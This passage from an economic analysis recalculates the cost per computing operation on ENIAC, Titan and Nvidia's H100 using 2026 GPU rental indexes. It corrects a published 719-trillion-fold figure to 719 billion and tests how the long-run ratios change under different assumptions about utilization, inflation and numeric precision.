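The laboratory's own figure for Titan works out at one dollar per node-hour, based on the $77,800 "asset cost" Rogers gave for the slower WL-LSMS run. MIT FutureTech's total of $127 million, spread over every node-hour in seven years, comes to 11 cents per node-hour.

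The cost of hardware cannot explain most of that gap. At the 2016 rate of use, a dollar per node-hour would come to $143 million a year, more than the whole Cray contract. The dollar presumably covers staff, storage and the building, and it may be closer to a price than a cost. Companies doing private research on Jaguar paid 5 cents per core-hour, according to Shimpi, or 60 cents an hour for a 12-core node.

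The table shows how the cost per operation changes with these assumptions. Every row except the MIT FutureTech one is a new calculation, and all use the inflation multiplier of 1.4.

| Assumption | Cost per operation, dollars of the time | Cost per operation, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed for seven years, never idle, total cost of $127 million | 3.3 × 10^-17 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| MIT FutureTech: 25% of peak for seven years, total cost of $127 million | 8.5 × 10^-17 | 1.2 × 10^-16 |
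| 12% of peak during the 870 million node-hours delivered, total cost of $155 million | 2.9 × 10^-16 | 4 × 10^-16 |
| One dollar per node-hour, 25% of peak | 7.7 × 10^-16 | 1.1 × 10^-15 |

The third row is the best estimate of what Titan's operations cost in hardware and electricity. It is a little over three times the published figure, a correction about as large as ENIAC's. The last row is nine times the published figure and is the most comparable to an H100's rent, which also covers the building and staff.

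### The price in dollars per GFLOP/s

AI Impacts, a research group that studies trends in AI and computing, had calculated Titan's price per GFLOP/s a decade earlier. Its *2015 FLOPS prices* divides the same $97 million by Titan's Linpack speed of 17.59 million GFLOP/s, which gives $5.51 per GFLOP/s.

A few steps turn this price for capacity into MIT FutureTech's cost per operation. Dividing $97 million by the peak speed instead of the Linpack speed lowers the price to $3.59 per GFLOP/s. At 25% utilization, delivering one GFLOP/s takes four GFLOP/s of peak speed, which costs $14.37. One GFLOP/s sustained for seven years amounts to 2.2 × 10^17 operations, so the hardware costs 6.5 × 10^-17 dollars per operation. Electricity adds 31%, which brings the total to 8.5 × 10^-17 dollars per operation.

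AI Impacts also spread the purchase price over three years. If Titan ran at its Linpack speed, 65% of peak, throughout, the hardware cost 5.8 × 10^-17 dollars per operation, about a tenth less than MIT FutureTech's figure. The two figures are close because three years at 65% of peak produce only slightly more operations than the seven years at 25% that MIT FutureTech assumed.

Titan was unusually cheap for a supercomputer. The other six existing machines that AI Impacts priced all cost more per GFLOP/s, up to $95. If the comparison used the most expensive machine as its middle point instead of Titan, the hardware price at that point would be 17 times as high.

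## The H100: what an hour's rent buys

Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022 and has since brought out faster chips, but many companies still rent it. MIT FutureTech assumed a rent of $1.50 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization of a 16-bit peak of 990 teraFLOP/s. The formula for a rented machine then gives:

**$1.50 / (990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) = $1.50 / (1.43 × 10^18) = $1.05 × 10^-18 per operation**

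At that rate, 10^26 operations take 70 million GPU-hours and cost $105 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish them in 29 days. On MIT FutureTech's assumptions, 17 H100s do as many operations per second as Titan, though on 16-bit numbers instead of Titan's 64-bit ones.

The peak speed is a fixed property of the chip. Utilization and rent are not, and the rent turns out to matter far more.

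### Utilization in large training runs

Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024 and trained on up to 16,384 H100s. This supports the 40% assumption, but only for the time the training program was running. Chips and cables fail often in a cluster of that size, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days.

A renter also pays for interruptions, so the better measure is total operations divided by total hours. Meta put the model's training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.8 million GPU-hours, which works out to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 35% of the H100's peak.

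The Chinese company DeepSeek reached about the same speed when training its V3 model, also from 2024. It used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but slower links between chips. V3 has 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses for each piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for this stage, so the chips again averaged 35% of their peak 16-bit speed.

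However, DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and it achieved only about 17% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Clark's 2024 estimate assumed 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, more than twice what DeepSeek achieved.

At 35% utilization and $1.50 an hour, each operation costs 1.2 × 10^-18 dollars, so 10^26 operations cost $120 million, which is 14% more than the published price.

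### What an H100 costs its owner

Epoch AI's figure for computing speed per dollar implies a purchase price of about $45,000 per H100. That is more than the chip alone usually costs, so the price presumably includes a share of the server and network.

Spread over four years, or 35,040 hours, $45,000 comes to $1.28 an hour. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling might double that to 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 11 cents an hour. At 40% utilization, the total of about $1.40 an hour comes to 9.8 × 10^-19 dollars per operation, or $98 million for 10^26 operations.

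If we count only the purchase and the electricity, as for ENIAC and Titan, an owned H100 costs slightly less per operation than MIT FutureTech's rented one. But a company that paid $45,000 for each H100 couldn't stay in business renting them out at $1.40 an hour. The table adds an owner's other costs. The interest rate and the allowance for the building, staff and repairs are assumptions, and all the amounts are new calculations.

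| Cost to the owner | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Purchase price of $45,000, spread over four years | 1.28 |
| Interest at 10% a year | 0.34 |
| Electricity | 0.11 |
| Building, staff and repairs | 0.20 |
| Hours when nobody rents the chip (20%) | 0.48 |
| Total before profit | about 2.40 |

The idle hours are a large item because no one can store computing time. When a chip goes unrented for an hour, its owner loses that hour's income for good, as the journalist 杨 notes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Paying customers have to cover the loss. The 20% in the table comes from *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper by Ornn, a company that publishes indexes of GPU rents. Ornn found that customers rented an average of 80% of the listed capacity of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, between March and September 2026, with the share rising from 74% to 90%. The H100's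 share may have been different.

The purchase price is the largest part of the hourly cost, and how much it adds depends on how long the chip can earn money. Spreading it over six years instead of four lowers the total in the table from $2.40 to about $1.87. Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argues that large technology companies assume their chips will last too long and so understate their costs for 2026 to 2028 by $176 billion. Mike Intrator, the chief executive of the GPU rental company CoreWeave, replies that its customers have signed contracts that run longer than the chips' depreciation period. Both arguments appear in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報).

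With either lifetime, $1.50 an hour is less than the full cost of buying an H100 and renting it out. An owner might still accept that rate rather than leave the chip idle, because the purchase is a sunk cost and $1.50 is far more than the hourly cost of electricity and staff.

### Rents since 2023

H100s were hard to get in 2023. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, wrote in October 2024 that they had rented for up to $8 an hour the year before, and that several marketplaces now offered them for less than $2. Clark had already used a price of $2 an hour in March 2024.

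The data company Silicon Data began a broader H100 price index in September 2024. According to 星島日報, the index then stood above its November 2026 level of about $3.11. It includes prices from the largest cloud companies as well as from smaller providers and private deals, so it is not surprising that it was higher than the cheapest offers at the time.

Silicon Data's index then fell to a little under $2 by November 2025, and has since risen by almost 60%. Intrator told investors that CoreWeave's rates for its A100 and H100 generations had also risen, by 30% to 50% in a single quarter of 2026.

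Ornn's index of H100 rents rose 22%, from $2.69 an hour in early August to $3.28 on September 7, the Korean journalist 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Companies that could not get enough of the newer chips were turning to the H100.

In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and large customers can usually negotiate a discount. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small, expensive provider counted about as much as a large, cheap one. The two figures also cover different periods, and EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly.

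The most recent figure is $2.95 for November 28, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which calls it an "implied" rental price and does not name the benchmark. It is close to Silicon Data's $3.11, so about $3 is a fair estimate of the market rent at the end of November.

The table converts these rents into costs per operation at 40% utilization. The last two columns are new calculations.

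| Rent | Dollars per GPU-hour | Cost of one operation (dollars) | Price of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's assumption | 1.50 | 1.05 × 10^-18 | $105 million |
| Silicon Data index, November 2025 | about 1.95 | 1.4 × 10^-18 | $137 million |
| Ornn index, early August 2026 | 2.69 | 1.9 × 10^-18 | $189 million |
| Ornn index, September 7, 2026 | 3.28 | 2.3 × 10^-18 | $230 million |
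| Completed rentals, October 16, 2026 | 2.74 | 1.9 × 10^-18 | $192 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | 2.5 × 10^-18 | $248 million |
| Silicon Data index, November 2026 | 3.11 | 2.2 × 10^-18 | $218 million |
| Implied price, November 28, 2026 | 2.95 | 2.1 × 10^-18 | $207 million |

Every rent from the second half of 2026 is at least 79% higher than the one MIT FutureTech used. At $2.95 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost almost twice the published $105 million. At the same rent and 35% utilization, they would cost $237 million.

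### Long contracts and large clusters

MIT FutureTech doesn't give a source for its $1.50, but that would be a reasonable price for someone willing to rent for years. In August 2026 Ornn put the hourly rate for a three-year H100 contract at 68% of the one-month rate, and for a five-year contract at 60%. If the one-month rate was close to August's $2.69, the five-year rate was about $1.61. These long-term rates are analysts' estimates, and Ornn cautions that nobody is obliged to trade at them.

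A low hourly rate on a long contract doesn't guarantee a low cost per operation. If a renter uses its chips only 80% of the time, it pays 25% more for each operation than it would at full use. A developer that rents 100,000 chips for five years and trains for a month has to find work for them in the other 59 months. In *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026), Faisal points out that the bills continue when training pauses, and describes a successful AI startup that has begun to resell time it can't use. The original report, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, is based on brokers' accounts.

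Training also needs thousands of chips in one place with fast links between them. The rent for such a cluster can move differently from the rent for a few chips. In late November SpaceX cut the rent of small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but added that large training clusters were still getting more expensive, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). Rent indexes may therefore understate what it costs to hire a cluster that could train a model like Claude Opus.

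### Is the newer B200 cheaper?

The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a peak speed of about 2,250 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.27 times the H100's. At equal utilization, it is cheaper per operation than the H100 only if its rent is less than 2.27 times as high.

The table compares the two chips and the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The September rents are from Ornn's index, and the November rents are implied prices from EconoTimes. Because the sources differ, comparing chips on the same date is safer than comparing one chip's rents across the two dates. The costs per operation are new calculations that assume 40% utilization for every chip.

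| Chip | Rent, September 7 | Cost of one operation | Rent, November 28 | Cost of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 2.3 × 10^-18 | $2.95 | 2.1 × 10^-18 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 3.2 × 10^-18 | $6.88 | 4.8 × 10^-18 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2.1 × 10^-18 | $9.52 | 2.9 × 10^-18 |

In September the B200 cost about 9% less per operation than the H100, but in November it cost 42% more. To match the H100 in November, it would have had to rent for about $6.70 an hour, or run at 57% utilization while the H100 ran at 40%.

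The November figure for the B200 is uncertain. EconoTimes reported that its implied rent rose by 4.7% in the week to November 28, whereas 财联社 cited Ornn data in which the hourly rate fell by 8.8% between November 8 and 24. But even at $10 an hour, the bottom of SpaceX's new range for small Blackwell clusters, each operation on a chip as fast as the B200 would cost 3.1 × 10^-18 dollars.

Renters pay these prices because they need more from a chip than 16-bit arithmetic. The clearest example is the H200, which in November cost more than twice as much as the H100 even though it could do no more operations per second at its peak. Renters pay extra for its larger, faster memory. A chip that holds more of a model exchanges less data with other chips, and one with faster memory spends less time waiting for data. The B200 also has more memory than the H100, and it can work with 4-bit numbers, which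 the H100 can't.

These advantages are greatest when a company runs a trained model to produce text, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. Ornn calculated the cost of producing a million tokens at September 1 rents, assuming the chips were fully used. For Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, it was 26 cents on an H100 and 16 cents on a B200. The B200 was therefore 38% cheaper per token, while a few days later it was only about 9% cheaper per operation.

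Newer chips are not always cheaper per token. Ornn also priced gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. A million tokens cost 15 cents on a B200, 27 cents on an H100 and 12 cents on an A100, the oldest of the three. The A100 and H100 results came from different software setups, which may explain part of the gap between them.

### How an old chip can become more expensive

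The rent on a four-year-old chip depends on what customers will pay for an hour on the chips that exist today, while the cost of making computation depends on what it takes to build and run new ones. The old chip's rent can therefore rise even though it does no more arithmetic than when it was new and Nvidia can now make chips that do much more.

In 2021, for example, a parts shortage held up the production of new cars, and buyers who couldn't get one bid up the price of used cars, which had not improved.

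In 2026, renters who wanted Blackwell chips could not get enough of them, so they competed for H100s. The rent of the newer chip sets a rough ceiling on the rent of the older one. If a customer cares only about 16-bit operations and can rent a B200, a Blackwell chip, for $9.52 an hour, an H100 is worth up to $4.19 an hour. If the B200's rent falls to $5 an hour, the H100 is worth only up to $2.20. The floor is the cost of running the chip, which might be 30 cents an hour, because an owner would switch it off rather than rent it for less. The rent can move anywhere between those limits without any change in the hardware.

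Credit also affects rents. 星島日報 cites a suggestion by the financial website ZeroHedge that part of the rise in the H100's rent came from lenders becoming less willing to accept chips as security for loans, which forced some companies to rent chips they would otherwise have bought.

The cost of owning a chip shows the underlying trend more clearly than its rent. A B200 uses more electricity than an H100, but less per operation at its peak. It is therefore cheaper per operation to own as long as its purchase price is no more than 2.27 times the H100's, or about $102,000 including the server and network. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. Even if the server and network doubled that, the total would be well under $102,000. So the owner's cost per operation probably fell between the two generations, even though the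 newer chip was more expensive to rent in November.

Shortages of this kind can end abruptly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late November. According to 财联社's account of that report, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. A new American export rule left chips in the United States that would otherwise have served customers elsewhere, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers reduced demand. Cheah said Featherless AI had just signed three- to five-year contracts for Blackwell chips at 20% below October's average rent.

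EconoTimes reported on November 28 that the H100's rent had risen 2.1% in a week. But Ornn's three-year and five-year rates imply that an H100 will rent for only 47% of the August one-month rate in the fourth and fifth years of a contract. If the August rate was about $2.69 an hour, the chip would then rent for about $1.26 an hour, and an operation would cost 9 × 10^-19 dollars.

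## How many trillion: the ratios and what changes them

Dividing one machine's cost per operation by another's shows how many times cheaper operations became. On MIT FutureTech's inputs, in 2026 dollars, the three ratios are:

**ENIAC to Titan: (8.63 × 10^-5) / (1.2 × 10^-16) = 7.19 × 10^11, or 719 billion**

**Titan to H100: (1.2 × 10^-16) / (1.05 × 10^-18) = 114**

**ENIAC to H100: (8.63 × 10^-5) / (1.05 × 10^-18) = 8.2 × 10^13, or 82 trillion**

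The third ratio is the product of the other two, so Titan's cost cancels out of it.

### The published figure of 719 trillion

The MIT FutureTech post gives the fall in price from ENIAC to Titan as "719 trillion-fold", but the correct figure is 719 billion-fold. Before rounding, 10^26 operations cost $8.63 billion trillion on ENIAC and $12 billion on Titan. Dividing the first price by the second gives about 719 billion.

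The post's other figures also rule out 719 trillion. Operations are cheaper on an H100 than on Titan, so the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan must be smaller than the 82 trillion-fold fall from ENIAC to the H100. If 719 trillion were right, 10^26 operations would have cost $12 million on Titan, about a ninth of their cost on H100s.

A copy of the post from May 17, 2026 still has the error, which also affects two of Brown and Fogelson's comparisons. They wrote that the gain in efficiency before 2012 was more than 6 trillion times the gain since then, but 719 billion divided by 114 is about 6 billion. Their comparison of hardware efficiency with spending on AI before 2012 is also off by a factor of a thousand.

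### Yearly rates

Even the corrected figure of 6 billion is a poor measure of how much progress slowed, because it compares 66 years with 14. Improvements in computing multiply from year to year, so a longer period produces a vastly larger ratio even at the same pace. Converting each ratio into a yearly rate removes this effect:

**yearly growth = ratio^(1/years) − 1**

From ENIAC to Titan, the number of operations per dollar grew by a factor of 719 billion over 66 years, an average compound rate of 51% a year. From Titan to the H100, it grew by a factor of 114 over 14 years, or 40% a year. The table also gives the number of doublings in each period and the average time each one took.

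| Period | Years | Ratio | Growth in operations per dollar | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC to Titan, 1946–2012 | 66 | 719 billion | 51% a year | 39.4 | 1.7 years |
| Titan to H100, 2012–2026 | 14 | 114 | 40% a year | 6.8 | 2.0 years |
| ENIAC to H100, 1946–2026 | 80 | 82 trillion | 49% a year | 46.2 | 1.7 years |

If operations per dollar had kept growing at 51% a year after 2012, they would have risen 327-fold by 2026 instead of 114-fold. The slowdown therefore made operations in 2026 about three times as expensive as they would otherwise have been. At the later rate of 40% a year, operations per dollar would have risen 5 billion-fold over the 66 years to 2012. Most of the difference between the two raw ratios therefore comes from the different lengths of the periods.

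Yearly rates are also less sensitive to errors than the ratios are, at least over long periods. If the fall from ENIAC to Titan really had been 719 trillion-fold, the growth rate would have been 68% a year instead of 51%. Tripling the ratio between ENIAC and Titan would raise the yearly rate only from 51% to 54%, while tripling the ratio for the 14 years between Titan and the H100 would raise it from 40% to 52%.

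The dates are also open to argument. The comparison uses the years when ENIAC and Titan were new, but the H100 was already four years old in 2026. Even so, 2026 is the right date for it because the rent of $1.50 an hour is a 2026 price. If the second period ended in 2022, when Nvidia began shipping the chip, a 114-fold gain in ten years would mean growth of 61% a year, and progress would seem to have sped up after 2012. But nobody could rent an H100 for $1.50 an hour in 2022. At the peak rent of $8 an hour in 2023, the gain over Titan was only about 21-fold in 11 years, or 32% a year, ignoring inflation since 2023.

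### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps MIT FutureTech's values for the others. All the results are new calculations.

| Changed assumption | ENIAC to Titan | Titan to H100 | ENIAC to H100 | Yearly growth before and after 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 719 billion | 114 | 82 trillion | 51%, 40% |
| ENIAC idle half the time | 1.4 trillion | 114 | 164 trillion | 53%, 40% |
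| ENIAC does only additions, 5,000 per second | 72 billion | 114 | 8.2 trillion | 46%, 40% |
| Titan at 40% utilization instead of 25% | 1.2 trillion | 71 | 82 trillion | 52%, 36% |
| Titan's estimated cost on the work it actually did | 216 billion | 380 | 82 trillion | 49%, 53% |
| H100 rent of $2.95 instead of $1.50 | 719 billion | 58 | 42 trillion | 51%, 34% |
| H100 at 35% utilization instead of 40% | 719 billion | 100 | 72 trillion | 51%, 39% |
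| Wages instead of prices as the measure of inflation | 1.3 trillion | about 126 | about 165 trillion | 53%, 41% |
| No adjustment for inflation | 60 billion | 81 | 4.8 trillion | 46%, 37% |

The ENIAC row with half the time idle is based on the machine drawing full power throughout. If it had used no electricity while idle, its cost per operation would have risen by two-thirds instead of doubling. Given the schedule at Aberdeen, ENIAC was probably idle for more than half of its nine years, so idle time is more likely to make the published ratio too low than too high.

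Titan ends one period and starts the next, so assuming higher utilization for it makes progress look faster before 2012 and slower afterwards. If Titan's utilization is 40%, the same as the H100's, the gap between the two growth rates widens to 16 percentage points. Assuming 40% is reasonable for someone who wanted to train an AI model on Titan and had rewritten the software to suit it.

The slowdown after 2012 depends on the cost assumed for Titan. At Titan's estimated cost on its real workload, a little over three times the published figure, growth was slightly faster after 2012 than before. The two rates are equal, at 49%, if Titan's cost is about 2.4 times the published figure, and the uncertainty in that cost is larger than a factor of 2.4.

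Replacing only Titan's cost with an estimate from real work is not quite fair, though, since the published ENIAC cost is also too low. Using more realistic figures for all three machines gives:

- ENIAC at 250 multiplications per second for 100 hours a week, or 2.9 × 10^-4 dollars per operation
- Titan at 12% of its peak speed during the hours when it ran jobs, or 4 × 10^-16 dollars
- an H100 at 35% utilization and $2.95 an hour, or 2.4 × 10^-18 dollars

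The ratio between ENIAC and Titan is then 726 billion, almost the same as the 719 billion from the published inputs, because both machines' costs rise by similar factors. Computation on the H100 is 169 times cheaper than on Titan and 123 trillion times cheaper than on ENIAC. Computation per dollar grew 51% a year before 2012 and 44% a year after, so growth still slowed, but by less.

### Rents and running costs

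The table uses a rent of $2.95 an hour, the H100's implied price for November 28, 2026, from EconoTimes. At the median advertised rate of $3.53 in EconoTimes' October report, the gain over Titan would be 48-fold. The Information reported that rents fell in late November. If that fall cut the H100's $2.95 rent by 35%, to about $1.92 an hour, the gain would be 89-fold.

These differences in rent are large compared with a 14-year gain. For the same chip, the estimated growth since 2012 is 40% a year at $1.50 and 32% at $3.53. They have little effect on the comparison with ENIAC, where the ratio is in the tens of trillions at any of these rents.

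The H100's rent also covers the building and staff, which the ENIAC and Titan figures leave out. Counting only the chip and its power, an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour, which makes its computation 122 times cheaper than Titan's instead of 114.

The missing costs can also be added to the older machines. The Army's 1951 charge of $800 a day for ENIAC comes to 2.4 × 10^-4 dollars per operation in 2026 money if the machine did 500 operations every second. Titan's "asset cost" of a dollar per node-hour comes to 1.1 × 10^-15 dollars per operation at 25% utilization. By these figures, an operation cost 114 trillion times as much on ENIAC, and 520 times as much on Titan, as on an H100 at $2.95 an hour. The Titan ratio is best treated as an upper estimate because the machine may have cost less than a dollar per node-hour to run.

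### Wages instead of prices

MIT FutureTech adjusted for inflation using consumer prices, so its ratios measure the cost of an operation in terms of goods such as groceries and shirts. Adjusting by wages instead would measure that cost in hours of work. Since pay has risen faster than prices, the cost has fallen more when measured in hours of work.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Hourly and weekly earnings of private production and nonsupervisory workers, 1947–2011* puts average hourly pay in the United States at $10.67 in 1947 and $19.47 in 2011, both in 2011 dollars. An hour's pay bought about 1.8 times as much in 2011 as in 1947. Multiplying the ratio of 719 billion by 1.8 gives 1.3 trillion.

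The table uses an assumed 0.7% annual rise in real pay after 2012, the rate the institute found for 2007 to 2011. This raises the ratio between Titan and the H100 from 114 to 126. Pay may have risen faster. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the average for all private employees in November 2026 at $38.10 an hour, almost twice the institute's figure for 2011. Comparing the two exaggerates the increase, because only the newer average includes managers. Even so, using the newer average would raise the ratio only to about 160.

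At $2.95 per GPU-hour, an hour's pay of $38.10 rents an H100 for about 13 hours, enough for 1.8 × 10^19 operations. In ENIAC's day, an hour's pay of $1 would have bought about 196,000 operations at the published cost, fewer than ENIAC did in seven minutes.

### Comparing at the same precision

The choice of precision changes the ratio between Titan and the H100 more than any assumption in the table. The published costs compare 64-bit operations on Titan with 16-bit operations on the H100, so the 114-fold gain reflects both cheaper hardware and less precise operations.

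Nvidia's specifications list peak 64-bit speeds of 34 teraFLOP/s for the H100's ordinary arithmetic units and 67 teraFLOP/s for its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Only calculations that consist largely of matrix multiplication, such as Linpack, can fully use the tensor cores, so the lower speed is the better guide for many scientific programs. (Nvidia's text above the specifications gives 60 teraFLOP/s, which matches the tensor-core speed of another version, the H100 NVL.) The listed 16-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s assumes sparsity, so MIT FutureTech used half of it.

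The table repeats the comparison for each speed, with the H100 at 40% utilization. The costs and ratios are new calculations.

| H100 arithmetic | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Cost of one operation at $1.50 an hour (dollars) | Gain over Titan at $1.50 | Gain over Titan at $2.95 | Gain over ENIAC at $1.50 | Gain over ENIAC at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 | 1.05 × 10^-18 | 114 | 58 | 82 trillion | 42 trillion |
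| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | 1.6 × 10^-17 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| 64-bit, ordinary units | 34 | 3.1 × 10^-17 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

For 64-bit work, the gain since Titan is between four and eight times at MIT FutureTech's rent, and between two and four times at the rent of late November 2026. The higher range amounts to growth of only 10% to 16% a year over 14 years, or a doubling every five to seven years, compared with less than two years before 2012. At $2.95 an hour and with the ordinary units, operations per dollar have doubled once since Titan.

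Even these figures favor the H100, because they assume 40% utilization for it and 25% for Titan. There is no obvious reason why scientific programs should use an H100 so much better. If both machines run at 25%, the 64-bit gain falls to between 2.4 and 4.8 times at a rent of $1.50 an hour, and to between 1.2 and 2.4 times at $2.95. The gain is this small partly because the rent covers more than Titan's costs do. An owner who pays $1.40 an hour for the chip and its electricity gets 2.6 to 5.2 times as many 64-bit operations per dollar as Titan delivered.

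### Why the 64-bit gain is so small

In 64-bit arithmetic, an H100 provides about four times as much speed per dollar as Titan did. Each of Titan's 18,688 nodes had a peak speed of about 1.4 teraFLOP/s, and an H100's ordinary units are about 24 times as fast as a whole node. Titan's $97 million contract works out to about $5,200 per node, or $7,300 in 2026 dollars. An H100 with its share of the server and network costs about $45,000, six times as much.

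Matching Titan's 64-bit peak would take about 800 H100s. They would cost roughly $36 million, compared with $136 million for Titan in 2026 dollars. Spreading Titan's price over seven years and the H100s' over four cuts that advantage by almost half.

The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* argues that building a faster supercomputer is much easier than making its calculations cheaper, and that the boom in generative AI has made GPUs more expensive than they might otherwise have been. Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic buy the same GPUs as AI developers, so the price reflects what the chips can do for both.

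### Which precision is fair

The right precision depends on the work. For a scientist who needs 64-bit numbers, the gain since 2012 is less than tenfold. The H100's 16-bit speed is relevant to a developer training a language model, but that developer wouldn't have used 64-bit numbers on Titan either, so the published ratio of 114 doesn't quite fit this case.

The natural choice on Titan would have been 32-bit numbers, because its GPUs processed them much faster than 64-bit numbers and gained no further speed from shorter ones. The Milky Way simulation sustained 24.8 petaFLOP/s, about a third of Titan's 32-bit peak, so that peak was about 75 petaFLOP/s, or 2.8 times the 64-bit peak. At 25% utilization, a 32-bit operation on Titan cost about 4.3 × 10^-17 dollars. A 16-bit operation on the H100 is 41 times cheaper if the GPU rents for $1.50 an hour and 21 times cheaper if it rents for $2.95.

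For AI training, a 41-fold gain is a better estimate than 114-fold. That is growth of 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. It still includes the benefit of going from 32 bits to 16, but this is a real saving for a developer whose model trains equally well with the shorter numbers. With 32-bit arithmetic on Titan, computation per dollar grew 2 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, or 54% a year, so the slowdown since 2012 looks larger for AI work than it does with the published inputs.

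ENIAC's numbers had ten decimal digits, or about 33 bits, so they were more precise than the H100's 16-bit numbers and less precise than its 64-bit ones. The lower precision of 16-bit numbers would have mattered to the Army, because the FP16 format can store a range of about 12,000 meters only to the nearest 8 meters, and each step of the calculation would add more rounding. With ten digits, ENIAC could store the same distance to a hundredth of a millimeter.

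The ratio of 82 trillion therefore compares ENIAC's arithmetic with less precise arithmetic on the H100. The H100's 64-bit arithmetic is more precise than ENIAC's, and at 64-bit speeds the ratio is still 2.8 to 5.6 trillion. At a rental price of $2.95 an hour, it is 1.4 to 2.8 trillion.

The ratio falls below a trillion only under several unfavorable assumptions at once. If ENIAC did only additions, at 5,000 per second without a break, and the H100 used its ordinary 64-bit units at $2.95 an hour, the ratio would be about 140 billion. With the more realistic ENIAC cost of 2.9 × 10^-4 dollars per operation, the ratio for the same H100 would be 4.8 trillion.

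### ENIAC's nine years on one chip

The ratios so far compare costs. Titan and the H100 can also be compared by time, using only their speeds. On MIT FutureTech's assumptions, a single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take 119 years to do as many operations as Titan did in seven years.

Running nonstop at 500 operations per second, ENIAC would have done 142 billion operations in its nine years. An H100 at 40% utilization does 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so it would do the same work in about 0.4 milliseconds. With its slower 64-bit units, it would take about a hundredth of a second.

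## What longer price records show

The ratio between ENIAC and Titan depends on only two machines, built 66 years apart, and either could have been unusually cheap or expensive for its time. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists the prices of many other computers and their speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers. In 1965, IBM's 360/65 provided 1.06 MIPS for $1,625,000, while its 1130 provided about 0.00003 MIPS for $32,550. The 360/65 provided about 700 times as many MIPS per dollar, so a comparison starting from the 1130 would show about 700 times as much progress as one starting from the 360/65.

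Records that cover many machines are less affected by such accidents and can also show what happened between the two dates. The 719 billion-fold ratio is equivalent to a tenfold gain in operations per dollar every 5.6 years, a rate that can be compared with other records.

### From hand calculation to 2006

The longest record comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), in which the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He estimated that the cost of a computation fell 7.1 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006 when adjusted for inflation, and 73 trillion-fold when measured in hours of work.

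His unit of speed is a person working by hand, roughly someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. No single test can compare that person with every later device, so Nordhaus used several:

- the time for an addition, for devices up to about 1944
- a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, for computers from the 1940s to the early 1970s, which rewards memory and longer numbers and counts the time spent on input and output as well as calculation
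- instructions per second, for computers up to the 1980s
- benchmark programs for later machines, including a suite called SPEC that has computers play chess and simulate the weather, among other tasks

He then chained the tests together. If a machine scores 10 on an old test and 400 on a new one, each point on the old test is worth 40 on the new one. That conversion puts machines measured on only one of the tests on the same scale.

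To estimate the cost of owning a machine, Nordhaus assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Interest and depreciation together therefore cost the owner about 20% of the machine's price each year, and he added operating costs where he could estimate them. On these assumptions, ENIAC's hardware would cost about $49 an hour, which is eight times its cost on MIT FutureTech's assumptions. Titan's hardware would cost six times as much as on MIT FutureTech's assumptions. Because both costs rise by similar factors, the ratio between them would change by only about 30%.

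### An uneven pace

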